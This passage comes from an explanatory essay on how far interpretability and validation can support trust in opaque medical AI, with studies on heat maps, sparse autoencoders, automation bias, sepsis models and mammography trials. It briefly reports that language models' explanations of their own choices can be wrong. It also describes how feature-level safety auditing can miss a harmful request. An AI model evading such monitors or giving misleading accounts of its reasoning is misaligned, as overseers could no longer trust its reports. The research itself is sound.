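Heat maps made people more hesitant about the faulty network, but a rating of 3 did not amount to rejecting it. Only participants who had both a warning and scores for named concepts rejected it. These scores measure how strongly a prediction depends on a concept, such as stripes, but someone has to choose the concept and supply examples of it.

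Attribution maps respond to whatever stands out in a picture, so they can highlight a shortcut that the network ignores. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Feature salience* by training networks on three sets of cat and dog pictures. In the first set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each did, so the watermark gave no information about the animal. The third had no watermarks. Networks trained on the first set relied on the watermark, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it no longer helped tell cats from dogs.

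The team then applied five popular methods to the same test pictures with and without the watermark. The watermark's area received about twice the average importance when the watermark was present, whichever training set the network had learned from. Its presence explained 45–67% of the variation in these scores, while whether it had been a clue in training or equally common in both classes explained only 2–3%. A simple edge-detecting filter, which has no access to the network, produced similar maps.

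An unfamiliar watermark can disturb a network that has never seen one, so the pixels highlighted in the maps may have affected the output. But the maps do not show that the network had learned to use the watermark as a clue, which is what people usually conclude from them. In a well-known 2019 study, researchers used a heat map to help discover that a network recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. Clark and colleagues tested that study's method with the same settings, and it highlighted watermarks in every condition.

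Other researchers are more hopeful. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) combines saliency maps from many images into a table of named regions, and reports that this exposes shortcuts even when they appear in only a small fraction of the images. Grote thinks single maps can catch obvious shortcuts, such as when networks detected COVID-19 from text markers on X-rays. He adds that although these maps show clinicians where to look, they don't show them what to see there.

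A language model can also explain itself in words, but a fluent explanation may be wrong. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models tune compilers, which translate code for a machine, and explain their choices. The choices often worked for reasons other than those the models gave.

### A feature that helps without being a clue

Even an accurate attribution score is easy to misread. Suppose a disease raises a blood reading by 10 points, old age raises it by 20, and half the patients in each age group are ill:

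| Patient | Reading | Reading minus 20 if old |
|---|---|---|
| Young, healthy | 100 | 100 |
| Young, ill | 110 | 110 |
| Old, healthy | 120 | 100 |
| Old, ill | 130 | 110 |

No single cut-off on the reading alone classifies more than three of the four groups correctly. A model that subtracts 20 points from old patients' readings classifies all four correctly. Age is a suppressor variable here, meaning that it is unrelated to the disease but lets the model remove an irrelevant influence from the reading.

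An attribution method would give age a score of 20 points, twice the effect of the disease. An auditor looking for age bias might reject the model, although it flags half of the young patients and half of the old ones, which is correct. A common way to check an attribution is to delete the feature and see whether accuracy falls. Deleting age would lower accuracy from 100% to 75%, which would seem to confirm that age is a clue to the disease.

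*Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) lists methods that assign importance to suppressors, including gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and the widely used SHAP. The methods that avoid this mostly depend on assumptions, such as linear relationships, that rarely hold for deep networks. The scores correctly reflect that the model's formula contains age, but interpreting them requires knowing how the features are related in the data. Even a formula simple enough to print, where anyone could see the −20, requires the same knowledge to interpret. According to *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), it is hard to estimate how much suppressors distort explanations in practice.

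### Replacement networks

Mechanistic interpretability has the more ambitious aim of working out the computation itself, as Nanda and colleagues did for modular addition. This is difficult in a language model because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, with features that are easier to read, to imitate part of the first. Ladner and Althoff (2026) call this an interpretable replacement network in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. One type, the sparse autoencoder, is trained to reproduce a layer's hidden values from a much longer list of features, only a few of which may be active at a time. For GPT-2, an early language model, it turns 768 hidden values into 24,576 features. Another language model then labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it.

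The labels describe the original model only to the extent that the replacement matches it. Ladner and Althoff tested nine replacement networks, built for five small language models, by rewording sentences and comparing the 20 most active features before and after. In the worst cases they found, changing one word to a synonym kept an average of roughly 11 to 18 of those features in the top 20, depending on the replacement network, and rephrasing the whole sentence kept roughly 5 to 14.

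In one of their examples, a request for instructions on how to "culture a sample", four of the eight most active features concerned biology. The team searched the range of hidden values spanned by harmless substitutions, such as "somebody" for "someone", and found a point at which all four dropped out. A safety auditor who read only the features would then have missed what the request was about. However, that point may not correspond to any sentence a person could type.

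Ladner and Althoff also worked out when someone can be certain of an interpretation. Let h be the hidden values, f the part of the model under study and g its replacement. The replacement is faithful on a set of hidden values H if, for some small δ,

|f(h) − g(h)| ≤ δ for every h in H

where the limit applies to each output value separately. Their program does not sample points from H. It passes the whole set through both networks at once and calculates bounds that the difference cannot exceed. They proved that if H is a box, meaning that each hidden value can vary by a fixed margin around its value for a real sentence, a positive answer from the program is always correct. A negative answer may only mean that the bounds were too loose.

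Similar bounds can certify that a feature stays among the most active. Suppose feature A always stays between 4 and 6 within the box, and no other feature can exceed 3. Then A must be the most active feature at every point in the box. If another feature could reach 5, this would not be certain. A feature is certain to remain in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest value. In the one layer of GPT-2 that the team tested this way, only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features met this condition, even after they retrained the replacement to be more faithful. This may be partly due to GPT-2 itself, because one-word substitutions changed its next-token prediction in 21% of cases.

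The guarantee applies to one layer at a time. Extending it to a whole model would require the possible outputs of each block of layers to fit inside the box for the next block, and the boxes the program can handle are still too small. The proof also covers only the numbers, not the labels. Ladner and Althoff cite a finding that replacement networks for models with random weights get label scores similar to those for trained models. Even a faithful replacement may have too few features to represent something dangerous.

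For someone deciding whether to use a model, the more basic limitation is that the certificate covers only small variations on a known input. Shortcuts usually fail on much less familiar inputs, such as X-rays from another hospital.

### Warning signs without an explanation

Doctors linked cholesterol to heart disease well before they understood the mechanism. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) look for similar markers of poor generalization in neural networks. They treat each picture's values in the network's second-to-last layer as a point, so the pictures of one class form a cloud. One marker is the number of directions in which the cloud spreads, with more weight on directions that matter for separating the classes. Another falls when the network has squeezed the clouds more than it needs to.

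In one experiment, researchers trained many networks on CIFAR-10, all with test accuracies between 88% and 95%. They then froze each network and trained only a new final layer to recognise classes that were not in CIFAR-10. Networks with heavily compressed clouds did worse on the new classes, and the original test accuracy was a poor predictor of performance on those classes.

The team next examined 20 published network designs, each available with an older set of weights and a newer set that had higher ImageNet accuracy. For 14 designs, the markers pointed clearly to one set, usually the older one. They were right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%) on other image collections, while choosing by ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time. The markers worked badly for some of the largest networks, and for one they were right in only one of nine comparisons.

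This is the best evidence so far that looking inside a model can improve on a test score, but it concerns networks retrained for new classes. When Chou and colleagues kept the classes the same and corrupted the pictures, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor. A clinic that grades the same disease with a different camera is closer to this second case.

In *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, Monin (2026) trained small networks to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, using pictures in which a coloured pixel revealed the answer. In many runs, accuracy on pictures without the pixel at first kept pace with accuracy on pictures with it, but later fell behind. Monin trained a simple predictor to predict this gap up to 200 steps ahead, using only quantities such as the network's confidence and the size of its weight changes over the previous 100 steps.

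The predictor was right 71–74% of the time on a balanced test, where guessing would give 50%. It raised a false alarm about 3% of the time in runs that never went wrong. On another type of network, its accuracy fell to 58%, or 65% if it used only measures of confidence and uncertainty. The shortcut was unusually simple, and Monin needed pictures without the pixel to identify the failures the predictor learned from. A developer who had such pictures could test the network on them.

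Neither of these methods identifies the features that a network uses. Their warnings are credible because earlier warnings proved correct, so the methods also need outcome validation. They can fail on unfamiliar networks, just as the networks can fail on unfamiliar pictures.

### Models built to be readable

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that, for consequential decisions, developers should build interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. As Grote describes her position, an interpretable model is constrained so that a person with the right background can follow it. For example, it might use only a few variables, or a higher value of some variable might always raise the predicted risk.

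Grote distinguishes a strong version of this idea, which uses only simple models such as regressions and decision trees, from a moderate one, which builds readable parts into deep networks. He doubts that the strong version can match deep learning on medical images. As an example of the moderate version, he discusses a network that reads mammograms. Radiologists marked the edges of lumps in some of its training images, and the network compares each new lump with typical examples it has learned. Its AUC was about 0.07 below the radiologists' 0.91. Grote notes that it was unclear how the network compared with an unconstrained one, or whether it helped doctors make fewer mistakes. He still prefers such models for medicine, partly because he expects them to be more stable from one hospital to the next, which external validation could test.

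A network built to use human concepts may also use other information. In a concept bottleneck model, one network estimates a list of named concepts and another makes the prediction from those estimates alone. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) reports a test in which such a model had to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". The pictures included no 4s or 5s, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no", which should have been no help with the task. The model should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

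This happens because the first network produces probabilities, not single answers. It might give an image of a 9 a 3% chance of being a 4, because the shapes are similar, but give an image of a 0 only a 0.1% chance of being a 4. The second network can use these differences to identify the digit. The same could happen in medicine. If a model's estimate of "increased tremor" helps it predict Parkinson's disease, that may be because the estimate contains other information about the patient.

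The leak occurred even though the first network in this experiment had learned its concepts before anyone gave it the odd-or-even task. Mahinpei and colleagues found that adding spare concepts to absorb the extra information did not prevent the leak, and neither did making the concepts uncorrelated. Yes-or-no answers can also leak information if there are enough concepts. However, developers can detect a leak by replacing the estimated concepts with the true ones. If the predictions get worse, the estimates contained extra information.

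A concept can also be a shortcut. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) gives the familiar example of a model that recognises wolves by the snow behind them. In its method, people look through a model's concepts and mark those that should not matter, so that developers can remove them and retrain the model. This is an advantage over an opaque model, provided that snow has its own labelled concept and information about it does not leak into the score for another concept, such as "grey fur".

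### What would change a decision

Suppose a hospital's X-ray network has passed its tests, and a heat map then highlights a tag in the corner of an image. Suppose also that one in ten such networks relies on the tag, and that the map highlights it for 95% of those networks and 80% of the others. The figures are invented but reflect the tendency Clark and colleagues found. With these figures, the map raises the probability that the network relies on the tag from 10% to only about 12%.

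The hospital should not reject the network on that evidence, but staff can follow it up by covering the tag on a few hundred X-rays and seeing whether the predictions change. If this check catches 90% of the networks that rely on the tag and wrongly flags 5% of the others, a positive result raises the probability that this network relies on the tag to about 70%. A map that highlights only the lungs would not justify skipping other checks, because some shortcuts, like the blurred background, do not show up clearly on a map.

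A buyer who plans to retrain the final layer for new classes could reasonably use the markers found by Chou and colleagues to choose between two networks with similar scores. The markers would not justify rejecting a network that had done well on the hospital's own patients. Monin's predictor and the certificates for replacement networks are not yet ready for use in such a decision.

The asthma rule is different because it alone was enough to change what the researchers did. They could read it and knew enough medicine to see the danger. If the misleading feature had been a texture in a chest X-ray that no doctor had described, they might have found it and still had no reason to object.

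## What are the risks for people who rely on predictions whose basis is unknown?

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI tools American regulators have approved for clinical decisions usually support a doctor instead of acting alone. The doctor can overrule a wrong prediction, but she cannot tell from a tool's success rate which predictions are wrong.

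Suppose a patient's retina has scars from earlier laser treatment. A doctor using the Scottish screening program could check whether it had counted the scars as exudates. Google's network would give her only a probability, such as 0.9. She does not know whether the network has learned to ignore laser scars, so she cannot tell whether this patient is an exception to the network's usual accuracy.

### Following wrong advice

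Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 American clinicians to choose treatments for hospital patients who were struggling to breathe. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The clinicians judged three patients on their own and then six with a model's help. Some saw all the model's predictions. For the others, the researchers withheld the wrong predictions and displayed the message "the model defers to you". The results below are for the decisions where the model was wrong, plus a few correct predictions that the researchers withheld to imitate an imperfect filter:

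| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Seeing wrong predictions made the clinicians perform worse than they did without help. Accepting a machine's output too readily, as they did, is called automation bias. Withholding the wrong predictions brought unneeded treatments back to their original level, but missed treatments did not return to theirs. The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that the message shown in place of a prediction did not mean the patient was free of the condition, but Jabbour and colleagues suspect that some still took it that way. Earlier evaluations of filters that withhold predictions had mostly assumed that clinicians would then act as if they had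 no AI.

Training in the use of AI does not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They then diagnosed six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. Those given error-free suggestions scored 84.9%, and those given suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether the flawed advice was worse than none.

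Experience seems to offer some protection against wrong predictions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an older study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced ones.

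Overruling AI more often would help people only if they overruled predictions that were wrong. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the advice was correct in 75% of trials. Participants rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 75% if they had always agreed. Richer displays of the advice made them agree with correct advice more often (77.4% of the time, up from 67.8%) but reject wrong advice less often (35.4%, down from 43.8%). *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) found a similar trade-off in a task about art, where the people who did best when the advice was misleading tended to do worse when it was correct.

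People do not always defer more to AI than to colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a 2026 study of mammograms, second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first opinion when it came from AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8%, compared with 85.0% with a person) because the AI raised more false alarms.

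A warning about particular answers may work better than general advice to be careful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 physicians, planted errors in half the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher, although the traffic light came with no explanation.

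### A symptom counted twice

Doctors often have information about a patient that a model lacks, and they should combine it with the model's prediction. To do this correctly, they have to know what information the prediction is already based on.

The calculation is easiest with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. A 10% risk is odds of 1 to 9, or 1/9. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common the evidence is among people with the disease as among people without it.

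In an invented example, 10% of the patients at a clinic have pneumonia. Fever occurs in 60% of those with pneumonia and 10% of the others, so its likelihood ratio is 6. A certain shadow on the X-ray has a likelihood ratio of 3. If fever and the shadow occur independently among patients with pneumonia, and also among those without it, the odds for a patient with both are

1/9 × 6 × 3 = 2

which is a probability of 67%.

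Suppose the model has already taken the fever into account and gives a risk of 67%. A doctor who thinks it used only the X-ray multiplies the odds by 6 again for the fever. This gives odds of 12 to 1, or a probability of 92%. Among 100 patients like this one, she would expect 92 to have pneumonia, but only 67 would.

She could also make the opposite mistake. If the model used only the X-ray, it gives a risk of 25%, and she should multiply the odds by 6. Her estimate depends on what she assumes:

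| | Model's estimate | Doctor adds the fever | Doctor leaves the estimate alone | Correct risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model has used the fever | 67% | 92% | 67% | 67% |
| Model has not used the fever | 25% | 67% | 25% | 67% |

A list of the model's inputs may not show whether its prediction already accounts for a fever. Very sick patients are more likely both to be X-rayed in bed and to have a fever, and a network that receives only the X-ray could still detect that the patient was in bed. The right multiplier would then be between 1 and 6. The clinic can estimate it without looking inside the network by comparing pneumonia rates in past patients with and without a fever who had the same predicted risk. If the rates are equal, the prediction already accounts for the fever.

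Radiologists can misjudge how to combine an algorithm's predictions with their own readings. Agarwal and colleagues had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without predictions from an algorithm that was more accurate than 78% of them. On average, the predictions did not improve their diagnoses. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, even though both came from the same X-ray. Their diagnoses did improve when they saw the patient's clinical history, which the algorithm did not have. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the algorithm alone.

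*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that a more capable AI can make people less accurate if its evidence overlaps heavily with theirs and they ignore the overlap. Distrust can partly make up for this, because a person who discounts the AI also discounts the evidence she would have counted twice. But people can also distrust the AI too much. In data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with a language model's help, participants gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The help still raised their accuracy by 21 points, but the stronger of the two models used would have done better alone than people did with its help.

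### Whether explanations help

If users make mistakes because they cannot see the basis of a prediction, an explanation might help. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* with nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician. The participants estimated fetal age from ultrasound images of the head, without taking their usual measurements. Each assessed 65 images in three stages, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and then with an explanation as well. The explanation highlighted parts of the image and showed similar parts of training images from fetuses of known age.

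The participants' average error was 23.5 days without the model and 15.7 days when they saw its estimate. When they also saw explanations, it was 14.3 days, a further drop small enough to be due to chance. Six participants did better with explanations and four did worse, two of them by more than four days. Nothing the researchers knew about the participants beforehand predicted who would benefit. The explanations did not significantly change the participants' trust in the model, although their answers leaned towards less trust. One participant said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so most participants would have done better by copying its estimates.

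With only ten participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports such a benefit in a larger trial, which randomly assigned 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 patients with no AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. A list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, did not clearly improve accuracy.

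Spitzer and colleagues' results only partly support their view that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot errors. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, 80.0% of the radiologists' diagnoses matched the model's first choice if they had seen the list, compared with 30.4% if they had seen the step-by-step reasoning. But the figure was almost the same, 30.6%, if they had seen the plain diagnosis. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, compared with 75%), so some of the benefit may have come from better answers. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage over the plain diagnosis after a statistical adjustment for this, but not in an analysis of only the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong.

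Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) warn in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that a post-hoc explanation can leave users with "ersatz understanding", the false impression that they know how a model works. They want regulators to ask how well a device performs when its intended users operate it. The two trials support this approach, since nobody could have predicted from the explanations alone that one format would help radiologists and another would not.

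### Predictions that change the outcome

Unlike a weather forecast, a medical prediction often affects the outcome it predicts. This was the problem with the pneumonia records, where asthma looked harmless because patients who had it received intensive care. Once a model is in use, its own predictions can change treatment and distort the records in the same way.

In one invented example, a model correctly predicts that 40 of 100 patients will lose their sight without treatment. Doctors treat all 100, and only 10 lose their sight. In another, a model predicts that 90 of 100 patients with a severe brain injury will die whatever doctors do. Only 40 would die with full treatment, but the doctors believe the prediction and withdraw treatment, and 90 die.

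| | Predicted | Would have happened without the model | Happened with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye model | 40 lose their sight | 40 lose their sight | 10 lose their sight |
| Brain injury model | 90 die | 40 die | 90 die |

The eye model saved the sight of 30 people, and the brain injury model led to 50 deaths. Someone who compares the models' predictions with outcomes would still conclude that the eye model greatly exaggerates the risk and that the brain injury model is perfectly calibrated.

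Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this subject performative prediction in 2020. In the usual formula for a model's risk, the cases come from a fixed distribution P. In theirs, the distribution depends on which model is in use:

R(f) = E[loss(f(x), y)], for pairs (x, y) from P_f

where P_f is the distribution that results when people act on the predictions of f. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best predictor of the data that its own use produces. Retraining a stable model on those data does not change it.

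A stable model does not necessarily do good. The brain injury model is stable because 90% of the patients it predicts will die do die. The eye model is unstable. If its developers retrain it on the new records, it will estimate the risk for such patients at 10%. Doctors may then stop treating them, in which case 40 of the next 100 will lose their sight and the next retraining will raise the estimate to 40% again. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under some conditions on the loss, repeated retraining converges if the data respond only weakly to changes in the model. The eye model does not meet this requirement, because a small change in its prediction can decide whether a patient gets treatment.

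In 2025 Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model can harm patients and still distinguish well between those at high and low risk after it is introduced. They also showed that a model that is well calibrated both before and after people start using it has not changed the outcomes, and so has been useless for making decisions.

Such errors are harder to find when people don't know the basis of a model's predictions. A doctor who could read a rule in the brain injury model might recognise that it reflected old decisions to withdraw treatment. Without a readable rule, the hospital can still discover the harm by comparing these patients with similar patients whose doctors did not use the model, but not by continuing to monitor the model's accuracy.

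### Refused without a reason

The professional who relies on a prediction is often not the person who bears its consequences. Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan because its records show a missed payment that really belongs to someone with the same name. If the bank tells her about the missed payment, she can send proof and have the error corrected. If it tells her only that her score was too low, she does not know what to dispute. She also cannot tell whether a higher income would help or whether the bank is penalising her for something it has no right to consider. The model's overall accuracy does not resolve her complaint, because its prediction about her may still be wrong.

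American law requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons. A lender that uses an opaque model can generate reasons with a post-hoc method, but those reasons may be wrong. Babic and colleagues note that these methods only approximate the model and that a tiny change in the input can change the explanation considerably. They argue that this can make it harder to trace a mistake.

One suggested remedy is to let people ask for the model's output on altered inputs, which does not require an explanation of the prediction. The applicant could have the bank run her application again without the missed payment. If the answer changes to yes, she knows that the payment decided her case and that correcting it is worth the effort. This works well for a form with a dozen entries but is much less useful for an X-ray, because a patient would not know which changes to try.

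Another remedy is to have a person decide the case again, which European data protection law already guarantees for some fully automated decisions. The experiments on wrong advice suggest that the reviewer should reach a decision before seeing the model's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent judgments by people and AI improves accuracy.

Babic and colleagues think these remedies are not enough for some decisions. If a hospital has too few dialysis machines and uses a model to decide who gets one, they recommend an interpretable model with rules fixed in advance, even if it is less accurate. A patient who is turned away can then check that the hospital applied the same rules to everyone. They do not ask for this when a model only detects irregular heartbeats, because the patient mainly needs a correct answer.

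It can also be unclear who is responsible when a prediction harms someone. Holm argues that clinicians must be able to justify the evidence they use, and that explanations would help them do so. Babic and colleagues are less demanding, and point out that many doctors prescribe drugs without knowing the details of the trials, because they trust the regulator and the experts who examined them. By that standard, a doctor is responsible for using a properly tested model on the kind of patient it was tested on, and the developer for the tests.

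Even if everyone involved meets these responsibilities, the model could still give a patient a wrong answer that nobody could have recognised. If compensation depends on showing that someone was at fault, she may receive nothing. A scheme that pays for harm regardless of fault would avoid this, because she would have to show only that the wrong answer injured her, not why the model gave it.

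## What testing is enough to justify using an opaque model?

If doctors may rely on any properly tested model, someone has to decide which tests count as proper. In medicine there are roughly six kinds, and developers tend to run them in this order:

| Test | What testers do | Doubt it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Random held-out test | Score the model on cases set aside at random from its own dataset | It may only have memorised its training cases |
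| Later data | Score it on newer cases from the same place | It may depend on conditions that have since changed |
| External validation | Score it on cases from places that supplied no training data | It may depend on one hospital's equipment, patients or habits |
| Silent running | Run it on current patients without showing anyone the results | It may go wrong on live data, or need a different threshold |
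| Randomised trial | Let chance decide which patients' doctors use it | Using it may not help patients, even if it predicts well |
| Monitoring | Keep measuring after release | It may have got worse since the tests |

The evidence generally gets stronger down to the randomised trial, but a later test doesn't always make an earlier one unnecessary. A trial in one city is better evidence that a model helps patients than any external validation, but it tells us less about how the model will predict in a new hospital than an external validation in twenty hospitals would. Monitoring comes last because it can only start once people use the model. Stress tests, which check for one required behaviour, can accompany any of the others.

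Silent running can reveal a serious problem even after a model has had good results elsewhere. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, first tested Google's mammography network on past scans from 115,973 women at five British screening services. The network caught more cancers than the first human reader. They then ran it silently at 12 sites in London.

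The network gives each scan a score, and a threshold determines which women it would recall for further tests. The team had set the threshold with data from 2016, but the silent run took place in 2023. In roughly the first two weeks, the network would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. It still ranked scans as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98 in both periods, so the main problem was the threshold. After the team adjusted it, the network's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

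### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection in which organs start to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to more than half of American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The first version was a form of logistic regression rather than a deep network, but it was opaque to hospitals because Epic kept it proprietary, so they had to judge it by its results, as they would a deep network.

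Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of them involved sepsis, and it missed the other 1,709 cases. Staff would have needed to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

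Epic and the University of Michigan team had measured different things. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic had identified cases from hospital bills and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official American definitions and left out scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, a member of the team, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

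The model's inputs also included antibiotics. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the likely reasons for the model's poor results. A model with that input can score well by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis, which is a form of leakage. A later study estimated how much this mattered. According to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, the model was right 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. This fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than guessing, for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

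Michigan was not an isolated case. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

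Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, uses a newer international definition of sepsis, and allows each hospital to adjust it to its own records. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. This time the independent results were similar or better. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had adjusted the model first:

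| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at all four. But most alerts were still false, and the right threshold varied so much that no hospital could safely copy another's. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to test the model on its own patients. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

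The Mass General Brigham hospitals tested the second version silently before deciding whether to use it. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) report an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 on the same 198,494 visits, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis they used. With the definition they had used to train the model, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors often request when they suspect sepsis. So even when a hospital tests a model on its own patients, it has to decide what counts as sepsis and how early a warning must come to be useful.

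A deep network won't necessarily do worse than a simpler model at a new site. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch, a deep learning model from Duke University's health system, in the emergency departments of another health system and found AUCs of 0.906 to 0.960. This shows that an opaque model can pass the kind of test that Epic's first version failed. It doesn't prove that Sepsis Watch is better, because the patients and methods differed from those in the Epic studies.

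### The MASAI trial

External validation cannot show whether patients benefit when doctors use a model. The Swedish MASAI trial came closer to showing this for breast screening.

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard reading or reading assisted by a program called Transpara. The program marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them would read it. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, using the program reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

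The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. They tend to be more aggressive than other breast cancers. Counting them is a much better test than asking whether the program agrees with radiologists, because a cancer that both overlooked can still appear later. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, reported the results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

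| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |
| Specificity | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI (ratio 0.88, confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, meaning that AI-supported reading was not worse by more than a set margin of 20%. The upper limit of 1.18 is just below 1.20, so the trial succeeded.

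The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The confidence interval includes 1, the value for no difference, and if there were no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact in Reducing* (Hall, 2026) reports that Gommers and colleagues acknowledged the trial was too small to show superiority. If the true reduction is 12%, a trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

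Sensitivity did improve by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.031), but this is harder to interpret. In this trial, sensitivity is the number of cancers that screening found, divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The figures in the table imply that screening found about 76 more cancers with AI (338 versus 262), but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers.

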